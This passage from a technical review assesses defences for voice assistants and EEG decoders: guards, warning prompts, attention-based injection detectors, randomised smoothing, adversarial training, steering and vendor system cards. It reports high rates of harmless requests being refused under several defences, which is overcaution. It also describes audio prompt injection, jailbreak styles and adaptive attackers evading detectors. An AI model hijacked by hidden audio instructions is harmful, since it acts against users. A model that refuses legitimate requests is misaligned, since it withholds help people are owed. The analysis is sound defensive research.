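The ten-model comparison by Feng and colleagues included VoiceShield, a guard modeled on text guards that takes the recording itself as input, using an encoder from speech recognition. It lowered the average attack success rate from 0.245 to 0.165 but raised the benign refusal rate from 0.171 to 0.307. The team also tested a written warning, the defensive prompt in the last column.

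| Attack | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Open pressure to comply | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| Story or role-play | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Request among harmless tasks | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| Different voices and languages, 20 tries | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 |
| Edited recordings, 20 tries | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| **Average** | **0.245** | **0.165** | **0.064** |
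| **Harmless requests refused** | **0.171** | **0.307** | **0.461** |

The averages include the plain readings, which are not really attacks. Without them, the three averages are 0.280, 0.190 and 0.077.

The guard stopped almost all attacks that openly pressed the model to comply, which have the most easily recognised wording. It did little against attackers who surrounded the request with harmless tasks or had 20 tries with different sounds.

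### Warnings in the model's instructions

The defensive prompt identifies the input as a spoken request and contains instructions to answer harmless requests normally and refuse practical help with harmful ones. It required no training and reduced attack success far more than the guard did. But it also led the models to refuse 46% of harmless requests, despite the explicit instruction to answer them.

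Feng and colleagues describe the guard as more precise and the prompt as more conservative, but the two refuse about the same number of additional harmless requests for each harmful answer they prevent. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful and spread evenly over the six rows above, the guard prevents 80 harmful answers and refuses about 136,000 more harmless requests, or 1,700 for each harmful answer prevented. The prompt prevents 181 and refuses about 290,000 more, or 1,600 for each. Few companies would accept either increase in harmless refusals for a general voice assistant.

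The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate and then the benign refusal rate.

| Model | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDashengLM-7B | 0.320 / 0.05 | 0.213 / 0.22 | 0.107 / 0.14 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 0.177 / 0.14 | 0.125 / 0.26 | 0.043 / 0.26 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.260 / 0.06 | 0.195 / 0.23 | 0.010 / 0.53 |
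| Voxtral-Small | 0.540 / 0.01 | 0.313 / 0.14 | 0.172 / 0.51 |

On MiDashengLM-7B, the warning prompt beat the guard on both measures. On Voxtral-Small, it made the model refuse half of harmless requests and raised the success rate of harmful requests placed among harmless tasks from 0.39 to 0.50. Developers can test a warning prompt on their own model in an afternoon, so they have little reason to rely on an average from other models.

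The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the prompt. An attacker who knew the prompt's wording could write stories or choose voices to get around it, which would probably raise the 0.064 figure.

A warning written for text may have no effect on speech inputs. Wang and colleagues tested Self-Reminder, a 2023 method that surrounds the user's request with reminders to answer responsibly. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused without and with the reminders.

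| Model | Written | Spoken | Text with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 81.3% → 93.7% | 83.5% → 83.2% | 57.9% → 81.3% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 83.7% → 99.3% | 79.3% → 79.3% | 84.1% → 98.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 77.8% → 99.3% | 76.3% → 76.0% | 34.6% → 80.0% |

The reminder helped all three models with written requests and with requests that combined text and video, but it made almost no difference when the same kind of request was spoken. This may be because the reminder surrounds the written part of the input, which a purely spoken request lacks. The defensive prompt, which did work on speech, mentions a spoken request in the audio. Testing both warnings on the same models would show whether the wording, the position or the choice of models explains the difference. The reminder also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On OmniBench, a test of understanding across images, sound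 and text, Baichuan-Omni's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 17.3%, and the other two models lost 4 and 6 points.

### Warnings and self-checks against hidden instructions

All of the defences so far look for a harmful request. A prompt injection may not contain one, since looking up a calendar and sending an email are ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues found no defences designed for audio injections, so they adapted several text defences and tested them against AudioHijack.

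The first defence tested, a warning with examples of normal and manipulated inputs, lowered the attack success rate by less than 0.07 for most kinds of misbehaviour. The attackers had prepared their recordings for a model without the warning, so it failed even against an attacker who did not know about it. The perturbation in these recordings acts directly on the model's output, without an audible instruction that a warning could tell the model to distrust.

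The team then had the model compare its own answer with the user's request and report any mismatch. This self-check caught 28% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of normal recordings. If one recording in 1,000 were malicious, users would see about 140 false alarms for every attack caught. The self-check caught openly malicious answers more often, but it almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a harmless request or claim that it could not hear, because such replies look like normal behaviour.

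### Detectors that look inside the model

A third method from text hides part of the input and measures how much the model's predictions change. In the audio version, Chen and colleagues masked some of the audio tokens. Given one altered and one clean recording, the detector rated the altered one as more suspicious 71% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the detector was set so that its rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were between 21% and 36%. WaveGuard, a detector made for speech recognisers, was right less than 60% of the time in the same kind of comparison. A defence can therefore fail to transfer even between two kinds of system that process speech.

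The most successful detector, which was not adapted from text, is a simple classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input). AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention towards the recording and away from the user's request, so the classifier uses the difference in attention between the two. It reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93.

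They then tested an adaptive attacker who draws less attention to the recording. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so the detector missed nearly a third of the attacks, up from 7%. Attack success dropped by no more than 0.10. This attacker adjusted only one setting, and someone who optimised the recording against the detector might do better.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half of the test recordings were malicious, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 imply false alarms on about 1.9% of clean recordings. With one malicious recording in 1,000, only about one alarm in 21 would be real. The detector could still be useful for prompting an agent to check with the user before it sends an email or downloads a file, where a false alarm adds only one extra question. The detector needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an online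 service would depend on the provider to run the detector.

### Text defences compared

The last column uses the three meanings of defence transfer: the same component works unchanged, the same method works after retraining or rewriting, or only the design principle still applies.

| Defence | Tested on | Effect | Cost | Sense of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Requests in one form | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refuses over 90% | No added cost | Same component, if the refusals come from text training |
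| Refusal training | Requests split between inputs | Refusals fall to about 75% and 50% on two models | No added cost | Same component, but weaker |
| Refusal vector from text, low strength | Text with image, audio or video | Refusals rise from 78.9% to 91.9% | Harmless refusals rise from 4.8% to 6.3% | Same component |
| OmniSteer | Text, speech and mixed inputs | Refusals rise from 69.9% to 91.2% | Harmless spoken requests refused by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rise from 14% to 24% | Same method, retrained |
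| Transcript filter in *AudioGuard* | Speech | 86% to 96% accuracy | Misses risks outside the words | Same method, retrained on imperfect transcripts |
| Guard of Zhu and colleagues | A modality left out of safety training | F1 changes by 3.4 points or less | Delay while it writes its reasons | Same component |
| VoiceShield guard | Speech | Attack success falls from 0.245 to 0.165 | Harmless refusals rise from 0.171 to 0.307; 0.136 seconds per check | Same principle, new audio classifier |
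| Self-Reminder | Speech | Almost none | Lower accuracy on ordinary tasks | Fails to transfer |
| Self-Reminder | Text with video | Refusals rise by 14 to 45 points | Lower accuracy on ordinary tasks | Same component |
| Defensive prompt | Speech | Attack success falls from 0.245 to 0.064 | Harmless refusals rise from 0.171 to 0.461 | Same method, rewritten for speech |
| Warning examples | Injections in audio | Attack success mostly falls by less than 0.07 | Longer instructions | Same method, with little effect |
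| Self-check | Injections in audio | Catches 28% | False alarms on 4% of clean recordings | Same method, with limited effect |
| Masking detector | Injections in audio | Error rates of 21% to 36% | Extra run of the model | Same method, adapted to audio tokens |
| Attention detector | Injections in audio | Recall of 0.93, or 0.69 against an adaptive attacker | Needs access to the model's internals | New defence, made for audio |

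## Noise, adversarial training and changes to a model's internal activity

Text filters and written warnings work on the meaning of a request, so they do little against a recording that sounds ordinary but contains a faint computed change. Developers can instead try to make the change ineffective by masking it with random noise, removing it from the input, training the model on altered inputs, or correcting the model's internal activity while it processes the signal. Some of these methods don't depend on words, so they could also be tried on biosignals.

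### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing is unusual among defences because it comes with a proof. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. From the votes, the system calculates p, a lower bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get the winning label. No change smaller than R can then alter the label, where

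R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change d, written ‖d‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared readings. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

An attacker who adds d to the input shifts every noisy copy by d. In the worst case, this lowers the winning label's share of the vote from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/s). The formula follows because that share stays above one half as long as ‖d‖ is less than R. More noise spreads the copies further apart, so the same shift has less effect.

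Cohen and colleagues published this formula in 2019, and it became well known through work on images. The text counterpart is SmoothLLM, a 2023 method that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers.

### Why audio needs so much noise

One second of speech with 16,000 readings and an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1 has a size of 0.1 × √16,000, or about 12.6. With s = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.023, so the guarantee covers only changes at least about 55 decibels quieter than the speech. AudioHijack's echo-like changes were only about 29 decibels quieter, which corresponds to a size of 0.45. Covering them requires s = 0.45 / 2.33 = 0.19, which means adding noise with almost twice the amplitude of the speech.

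Longer clips make this worse, because a change of constant loudness grows in size with the square root of the clip's length while R stays the same.

| Length of clip | Quietness of the changes covered when s = 0.01 | Noise needed to cover a change 29 dB quieter than the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 55 dB below the speech | 1.9 times the speech's amplitude |
| 5 seconds | 62 dB below | 4.3 times |
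| 15 seconds | 66 dB below | 7.5 times |
| 60 seconds | 72 dB below | 15 times |

Testing more noisy copies increases the certified radius only slowly. If 100 copies all get the same label, the lower bound p on that label's probability under noise is 0.933 at 99.9% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.5. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.2, so 100 times the computation roughly doubles the radius.

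In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) measured such guarantees on one-second spoken keywords and five-second environmental sounds. At the highest noise level tested, 2% of the recordings' average amplitude, the smoothed classifier was right, with some guarantee, on 92.1% of the keywords and 65.5% of the other sounds. The typical guarantee covered changes 66 decibels quieter than the keywords and 73 decibels quieter than the other sounds. This seven-decibel gap is what we would expect from the difference in length. The typical radius was also the largest that 10,000 noisy copies can give at that noise level, so these classifiers could probably have tolerated more noise. To cover changes as loud as AudioHijack's, the radius would still need to be about 70 times larger for the keywords and more than 150 times larger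 for the other sounds.

A published radius can also apply to a different signal from the one an attacker changes. Many audio classifiers first turn the waveform into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. When Park and colleagues added the noise to the spectrogram instead, the score on environmental sounds rose to 68.4%. But that guarantee covers small changes to the spectrogram, while an attacker with a sound file changes the waveform.

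Smoothing also requires a classifier that already works well on noisy input. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) describes this as the main requirement.

### Why one label is not enough

Voting works when there are few possible answers, but a speech recogniser can produce an enormous number of sentences. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. They instead voted word by word, using a method for combining several recognisers. With noise of s = 0.02, voting reduced the share of words an older recogniser got wrong from 63% to 50%. Also training the recogniser on noisy speech reduced this to 12%, close to its 9.7% on clean speech without any defence. The formula for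 R doesn't cover a vote on separate words, so this method has no formal guarantee.

Open-ended answers are even harder to smooth, because two differently worded answers may both be correct. A developer could reduce each answer to a label, such as whether the assistant tried to send an email, and smooth the labels. The guarantee would then cover whether the assistant tries to send an email, but not the email's content or recipient. Smoothing would also preserve the model's existing mistakes. If a model already complies with a harmful request set in a story, smoothing makes it comply more consistently.

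In *SmoothGuard*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed voting on whole answers. The system runs the model on the original input and nine noisy copies of it, converts the ten answers into vectors representing their meaning, and sorts them into two groups. It then returns the most typical answer from the larger group. The method is designed for images and audio, but they tested it only on images, with an adversarial image they had prepared in advance. The attack success rate fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with little loss of quality on ordinary questions.

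These results come with no guarantee, and each request takes ten runs of the model. The vote helps only if the noise breaks the attack in most of the copies. An attacker who knew about the noise could prepare an image that survives it, and Su and colleagues did not test such an image. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the defence would work for speech, where even one extra run delays the reply.

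### Cleaning the audio

Purification is meant to remove the attacker's change before the model receives the recording. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) compared their own defence with an ordinary noise-removal program. The perturbations they computed raised Qwen2-Audio's compliance with harmful spoken requests from zero on the unaltered recordings to 79.5%. After noise removal, the attack success rate fell to 0.8%.

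The cleaning also removed useful sound. The share of wrong words in transcripts of clear speech rose from 2.6% to 3.4%, and the average score for answers about audio fell from 6.77 to 6.28 out of 10. Adding white noise was much worse. Even the lowest level tested raised the error rate to 7.3% and lowered the score to 5.96.

The 0.8% figure is probably far too optimistic if the attacker knows about the cleaning step. Djanibekov and colleagues prepared the recordings against the undefended model and did not adjust them afterwards. Olivier and Raj report that adaptive attackers got past two earlier types of defence for speech recognisers, MP3 compression and coarser rounding.

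Olivier and Raj also show how to run a fairer test. Their attacker averages the gradient over 16 noisy runs so that random noise doesn't hide the right direction, and calculates it as if the cleaning step changed nothing. Even then, perturbations had to be ten times larger than on the undefended recogniser to get part of the attacker's sentence into the transcript. That recogniser is now old, but researchers could use the same two techniques to test any cleaning step in front of a current audio-language model.

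### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training process. In ordinary training, a developer looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small. In adversarial training, the developer solves a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Here y is the correct answer for input x. Training alternates between the attacker's task, finding the allowed change d that most worsens the current model's performance (the inner maximum), and the developer's task, adjusting the model so that even this change does little damage (the outer minimum). For EEG, d may change each reading by at most ε, which is usually a fraction of the signal's standard deviation.

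The inner step adds a lot of computation to training. A one-step attack requires one extra gradient per example, and a stronger attack requires ten or more. At AudioHijack's rate of 32 minutes for a one-minute clip, one pass through 10,000 such clips would take 222 days, so developers of audio-language models would have to train on much weaker attacks. EEG decoders are small enough to make the method practical. EEGNet, a common design, has only 1,676 parameters in one of the studies below.

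### Results on EEG

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, June 2026) reports EEG results that are hard to interpret. Chowdhury and Hossain compared their own small network with three existing ones, using spectrogram images made from recordings of nine people imagining movements and 15 people in treatment for depression. Their network scored 88.2% on clean data and 73.0% under a one-step attack, but between 99.9% and 100% at the three attack strengths they list separately.

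An effective attack cannot raise a classifier's accuracy. The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute its change to the input, so a network trained on such examples might learn to infer the label from that change. Chowdhury and Hossain instead attribute the result to the spectrograms and the averaging of ten trained copies. They leave adversarial training to future work, so the study is not evidence that it protects EEG systems. Their results also do not cover multi-step attacks or attackers who adapt.

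Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), who are not the team behind AudioHijack, provide better evidence in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*. They used five datasets and three networks. Before training, they aligned the data from each recording session by calculating R̄, the average of XXᵀ over the session's trials X, and replacing each trial with R̄^(−1/2)X. This makes sessions statistically more alike and needs no labels.

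The table shows EEGNet's accuracy at classifying four imagined movements, where guessing would score 25%. The attacker used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with full access to the defended network. Attack strength is the largest change to any reading, as a fraction of the signal's standard deviation.

| Training | No attack | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.03 | Strength 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
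| Ordinary | 60.8% | 35.6% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial, at strength 0.01 | 56.0% | 48.3% | 33.7% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary, with alignment | 69.8% | 57.5% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial at 0.01, with alignment | 73.3% | 66.8% | 51.1% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial at 0.05, with alignment | 67.5% | 64.7% | 59.2% | 53.0% |

Without alignment, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data by nearly five points. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) describes such a loss as typical. With alignment, low-strength training improved accuracy both with and without an attack. Higher-strength training protected better against strong attacks but reduced the gain on clean data.

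Alignment alone protected this network about as well as adversarial training alone, which suggests that part of the weakness came from differences between sessions. The attack tests were offline and calculated the average from all of a session's trials. A live system has to build up this average trial by trial, and an attacker who altered many early trials could distort it. Chen, Wang and Wu tested the trial-by-trial version only on clean data.

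People often want to use a device without calibrating it first. Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) tested *SAFE* on people whose recordings were not in the training data, using five datasets. SAFE uses federated learning, so each person's recordings stay on their own device and only model parameters go to a central server. It adds adversarial training, a rescaling step that uses a small batch of recent trials, and training against small changes to the model's own parameters.

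| Training | Six imagined movements: clean | Six imagined movements: attacked | Target or non-target: clean | Target or non-target: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, no defence | 35.5% | 10.3% | 77.2% | 67.0% |
| With adversarial training | 26.1% | 20.3% | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| With rescaling | 42.3% | 12.9% | 81.2% | 71.0% |
| Full method | 41.9% | 27.8% | 81.6% | 75.1% |

The figures are balanced accuracies, and the attacked columns show averages over attacks with full access to the model. Guessing would score 16.7% on classifying six imagined movements and 50% on detecting the brain response that a speller relies on. Adversarial training alone greatly reduced clean accuracy on the movement task but not on the speller task. The full method protected the speller task fairly well. On the movement task, it more than doubled accuracy under attack, but a decoder that is right 28% or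 even 42% of the time is too inaccurate to control a wheelchair safely.

These tests computed the attack directly on the defended model, which is most of what an adaptive attacker would do against adversarial training, so they are harder to pass than the audio-cleaning test. But Jia and colleagues always processed test trials in batches of eight. At four seconds per trial, a live system would need at least 32 seconds of EEG to fill a batch, which is far too long for steering. A useful follow-up would repeat the test with one trial at a time.

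Neither study shows that the large public EEG encoders can resist attacks. Cong and colleagues say the robustness of such models to attack is largely unexplored. Their attack on systems built from public encoders changed readings by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, twice the maximum in the tests with full access.

### Patching a speech model

Patching and steering both alter a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. Activation patching replaces some of these numbers with the ones a clean version of the recording would have produced.

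Djanibekov and colleagues first measured how much an attack disturbs each neuron by averaging the absolute difference between the neuron's activations on the altered and original recordings. They then patched the neurons with the largest differences. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language-model part of Qwen2-Audio stopped nearly all the attacks. The score for answers about audio was 6.80, compared with 6.77 without a defence, and the word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.6% to 3.2%.

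For that result, the team measured safety by patching with activations from the attacker's unaltered recording, which a real defender would never have, but measured quality using a cleaned version. In practice, patching could work only as well as the cleaning program. Patching also triples the computing needed for each request, and an adaptive attacker could optimise the recording against the cleaning and patching together.

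Another variant shows why safety and quality need separate tests. Adding a constant to the most sensitive neurons in the audio encoder gave a high defence rate, but the model then got 86% of words wrong on clear speech. The judge searched for certain phrases, so it could count nonsense as a safe answer.

### Steering towards refusal

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to push it towards a certain behaviour. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, first tried vectors calculated from speech, which made two models less safe. On Qwen2-Audio, the attack success rate for one set of harmful spoken requests rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with one vector and 90.8% with another.

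They conclude that speech activations are unsuitable for steering, but the first speech vector may have failed for a simpler reason. It pointed from harmful requests towards harmless ones, so adding it may have made harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model. The text vector that strengthened refusals in the AdvBench-Omni experiments pointed the opposite way. It is harder to explain why the second speech vector, which pointed from compliance to refusal, also failed. The speech and text vectors in AdvBench-Omni had almost the same direction, but those experiments used a newer model.

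SARSteer takes its direction from text. Lin and colleagues added a written refusal sentence to harmful spoken requests and measured the average change v in the hidden states. Adding v directly also made the model refuse harmless requests. They therefore found the ten main directions in which harmless requests vary, arranged them as the columns of a matrix U, and removed that part of v:

v′ = v − UUᵀv

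The system adds a small multiple of v′ while the model writes its answer, and this addition takes very little computation. On the same set of requests, attack success fell to 10.8% on Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% on Kimi-Audio. General scores changed by only 0.1 out of 10.

The effect on harmless requests is less clear. Lin and colleagues report that on Qwen2-Audio, the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones accepted rose from 70.2% to 80.0%. This average can rise even if the model refuses more harmless requests, as long as refusals of harmful ones increase more. On the undefended model, the refusal rate for harmful requests and the attack success rate add up to 114%, so some answers must have counted as both refusals and successful attacks. The requests were the same with and without the defence, so the results don't show how well SARSteer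 would work against an attacker who adapts to the steering.

### Marking danger in images and video

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, start from the idea that a model can recognise danger in words but loses the signal when the danger is in a picture. Their method takes the model's own vectors for words such as "violence" and compares them with the vectors for each small part of an image or video frame. If a part h is similar enough to a risk word's vector u, the system adds some of u to it:

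h′ = h + Σ cos(h, u) · u/‖u‖

The sum covers only the risk words above a similarity threshold. The system does this once, before the first layer of the language model. Changing the highest-risk 0.5% to 1% of parts was enough. Changing more added little protection and made the model worse at describing images.

The team tested the method on both kinds of request in Video-SafetyBench.

| Model | Openly harmful requests: before → after | Harmless-looking requests: before → after |
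|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-7B | 29.3% → 3.2% | 41.0% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.0% → 0% | 7.0% → 0% |

On images, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.6-7B fell from 49.4% to 3.6%. The average time per request rose by 13.2%, from 2.35 to 2.66 seconds, and scores on a visual reasoning test dropped by at most 0.4 points.

The method brings large gains with small drawbacks, but the quality tests use ordinary images. A moderator who asks for a description of a violent video, or a journalist who asks about war footage, has a legitimate reason to show the model images that the method marks as dangerous. Testing such requests would show how often the defended model refuses them. The defense also needs testing against adaptive attackers, who could choose pictures that stay below the similarity threshold or spread dangerous content across several frames.

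### Signals with no refusal to trigger

SARSteer and Risk Awareness Injection can't be applied unchanged to an EEG decoder that sorts every input into left hand, right hand, feet or tongue, because the decoder has no refusal to strengthen and no scalp voltage corresponds to the word "violence". A developer would first have to add an output such as "no command" and train the decoder to use it for doubtful signals. Steering might then push the decoder towards that output, but calculating the steering direction would require examples of attacked EEG instead of a written sentence.

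Activation patching doesn't depend on a model's ability to refuse requests, so it could also be used with an EEG decoder, which would take some of its activations from a filtered copy of the EEG. Designing the filter is difficult because a perturbation can occupy the same frequencies as the brain activity that the decoder needs. The same problem limits purification, and a filter made for speech would be useless for EEG.

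Randomised smoothing suits biosignals better than speech in two respects. A decoder chooses between a few labels, so voting works, and small decoders can process thousands of noisy copies with little computation. The amount of noise required is a problem, though. A two-second trial from a 22-channel EEG can have 5,632 numbers. If each channel has a standard deviation of 1, a change of 0.05 in every reading has size 0.05 × √5,632 = 3.75. Guaranteeing that this change won't alter the label, at p = 0.99, takes noise 1.6 times as strong as the EEG. Eight seconds of PPG at 25 readings a second has only 200 numbers, and the same calculation gives noise 0.3 times as strong as the signal. Smoothing is therefore more promising for slow signals from a single sensor. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests EEG foundation models with random noise and missing channels, and tests like these can show how much noise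 a decoder tolerates before anyone tries to smooth it.

The vote also lets the system abstain. If fewer than, say, 90% of the noisy copies give the same result, a wheelchair could stay where it is and a speller could leave the letter blank. Abstaining is riskier for a heart monitor, which might miss a real alarm, so its doubtful results should go to a person. The guarantee covers only small changes. A replayed recording or a strong radio signal can replace the whole input, and the noisy copies would then give the result the attacker chose.

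Adversarial training transfers best to other types of signal because it needs only labelled signals and a definition of the changes an attacker could make. Developers would have to retrain the model for each type of signal, using changes that suit the sensor. For a standard ECG, for example, the simulated attacks used in training should keep lead II equal to the sum of leads I and III. Otherwise the model may learn to resist changes that a simple check of the leads would catch, but remain vulnerable to changes that would pass it.

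## What deployed voice products and brain-sensing devices show

Commercial products include monitoring, permissions and account rules that laboratory experiments mostly leave out. The main public evidence of how complete voice products behave comes from the safety documents that companies publish. For brain-sensing devices, much of the evidence comes from journalists, outside researchers and, in one case, a customer.

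### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live

OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026 in two versions, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. In the system card, a document about a model's safety, OpenAI compares both with the models behind its previous voice mode. One set of tests uses recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations. The other uses synthetic speech made from prompts that OpenAI wrote based on its safety policies. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

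| Category | Real audio: previous model | Real audio: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: previous model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
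| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The largest gain on real audio was for illicit behaviour, where the mini version also improved, from 0.60 to 0.94. But OpenAI built the real-audio tests around cases that the previous models did not handle well. The scores therefore don't show how often GPT-Live misbehaves in ordinary use, and they favour the new models. For example, an old and a new model could be equally safe, each failing a random tenth of requests independently of the other. If the old model had failed half of the requests chosen for a test, it would score 0.50 and the new one 0.90. The synthetic tests are somewhat better evidence of real progress, because OpenAI aimed them at weak areas instead of individual failures.

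GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance with real audio, down from the previous model's 0.88, even though this bias should have favoured GPT-Live-1. OpenAI notes that the difference is not statistically significant but does not give the number of prompts. A six-point drop would be significant at the usual 5% level with more than about 320 prompts, so this category probably had fewer. With so few prompts, a real rise in failures from 12% to 18% could easily go undetected.

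On synthetic speech, the score for the same category rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI warns that success on synthetic prompts may not carry over to production. Synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often ambiguous and have a longer history, and some users keep trying to steer the model towards an unsafe answer. Emotional reliance probably develops over many conversations, so a constructed prompt may be a poor test of it. However, synthetic prompts are not always easier, since GPT-Live-1 scored higher on mental health with real audio (0.90) than with synthetic speech (0.84).

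OpenAI describes the real-audio test as transcribing each recording, generating the model's response and evaluating it. This description leaves unclear whether the model received the recording or the transcript. If it received the transcript, the test cannot reveal any effect of tone or background noise.

The card has no score for prompt injection through sound, the attack that would most directly harm a user. It also doesn't report how often the models refuse harmless requests, how often attacks succeed over repeated tries, or how often the live checks work. OpenAI had internal and external testers attack the models in several languages, with the surrounding safeguards switched off. Their methods included child-like voices, impersonation and altered audio. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but it published no figures. It also doesn't say whether the testers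 who altered audio were playing a user seeking a forbidden answer or a stranger tampering with a recording.

### An update with lower scores

GPT-Live-1.1 became ChatGPT's voice for paying subscribers on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, the new models mostly match their predecessors but did worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and cruelty. OpenAI intends to look for the causes.

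Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, drawing on an analysis by the website i-SCOOP, calls the four declines in the ChatGPT version significant. The version for outside developers improved in eight categories. A company reading about the safety of "GPT-Live-1.1" therefore needs to know which version the tests covered.

Emotional reliance has now declined in two consecutive releases, so the first drop looks less like chance. This is only weak evidence, because the two cards may not use the same prompts. It better supports rerunning the full set of tests at every update, including on categories where the previous version did well.

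### Google's card for Gemini Live

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live accepts audio, images, video and text. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), published in March, reports results on three capability tests but no attack success rate or refusal rate for any of these inputs. In one test, the model has to book travel from spoken requests by making a series of linked function calls. It scored 90.8%, compared with 71.5% for its predecessor. More reliable tool calls make an assistant more useful to its owner, but also to an attacker who hides an instruction in its audio. Google could repeat the travel test with the request placed in a recording that the user has asked the model to summarise.

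Google lists its content policies and the types of safety evaluation it ran, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for risks and mitigations. For the most severe risks, it relies on tests of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not reach the company's danger thresholds. This reasoning is sound for dangerous knowledge, since a weaker model is unlikely to know more about weapons than a stronger one, but not for resistance to manipulation, because a weaker model may be easier to fool.

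The model's settings could also matter. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 95.9% on a test of reasoning about speech when set to think at length, and 70.5% when set to think as little as possible. Products for live conversation have a reason to choose the second setting because it is faster, so a refusal rate measured at the slower setting might not apply to them.

Without the missing figures, a customer cannot compare the two companies' products on any attack. The omission is not evidence that Google's model is unsafe or that Google didn't test it.

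### Checks around the model

The live checks that OpenAI built into GPT-Live can steer an answer, end a call, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. Automated monitors can also make the service worse for people who abuse it repeatedly, and OpenAI can act against their accounts.

These measures suit jailbreaks much better than prompt injection. When the user is the victim, acting against the account would punish the wrong person, and ending the call does not undo an email the assistant has already sent. The monitors also have to be extremely accurate at this scale. If 150 million people each have one conversation a week and the system wrongly ends one in 10,000, it cuts off 15,000 people a week. Some of them may be in a crisis, and being cut off could harm them.

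OpenAI also limits what the voice models can do on their own. At launch they had no broad access to tools and could not run code. OpenAI says it will reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the models more tools.

When GPT-Live delegates harder work to another model, protection depends on that model's safeguards. OpenAI lets developers pair GPT-Live-1 with another company's model, whose safeguards may be weaker. Even a well-defended text model may follow an attacker's instruction if the voice model passes it on as the user's. The simulated bank agents faced this problem when they transferred money after a corrupted speech recogniser changed the transcript.

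OpenAI's sample code for developers connects GPT-Live-1 to the coding agent Codex in read-only mode, so a spoken question can make Codex read a project's files but not change them. OpenAI also sells Presence, a product whose voice agents take only approved actions and pass cases to a person when needed.

Permissions are especially important for voice agents that answer the telephone. Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 in a service that answers calls about reservations and food orders. Callers are strangers to the business that runs the agent, so the business has to treat everything they say as untrusted. The agent needs permission to take a booking, but not to read out other guests' names.

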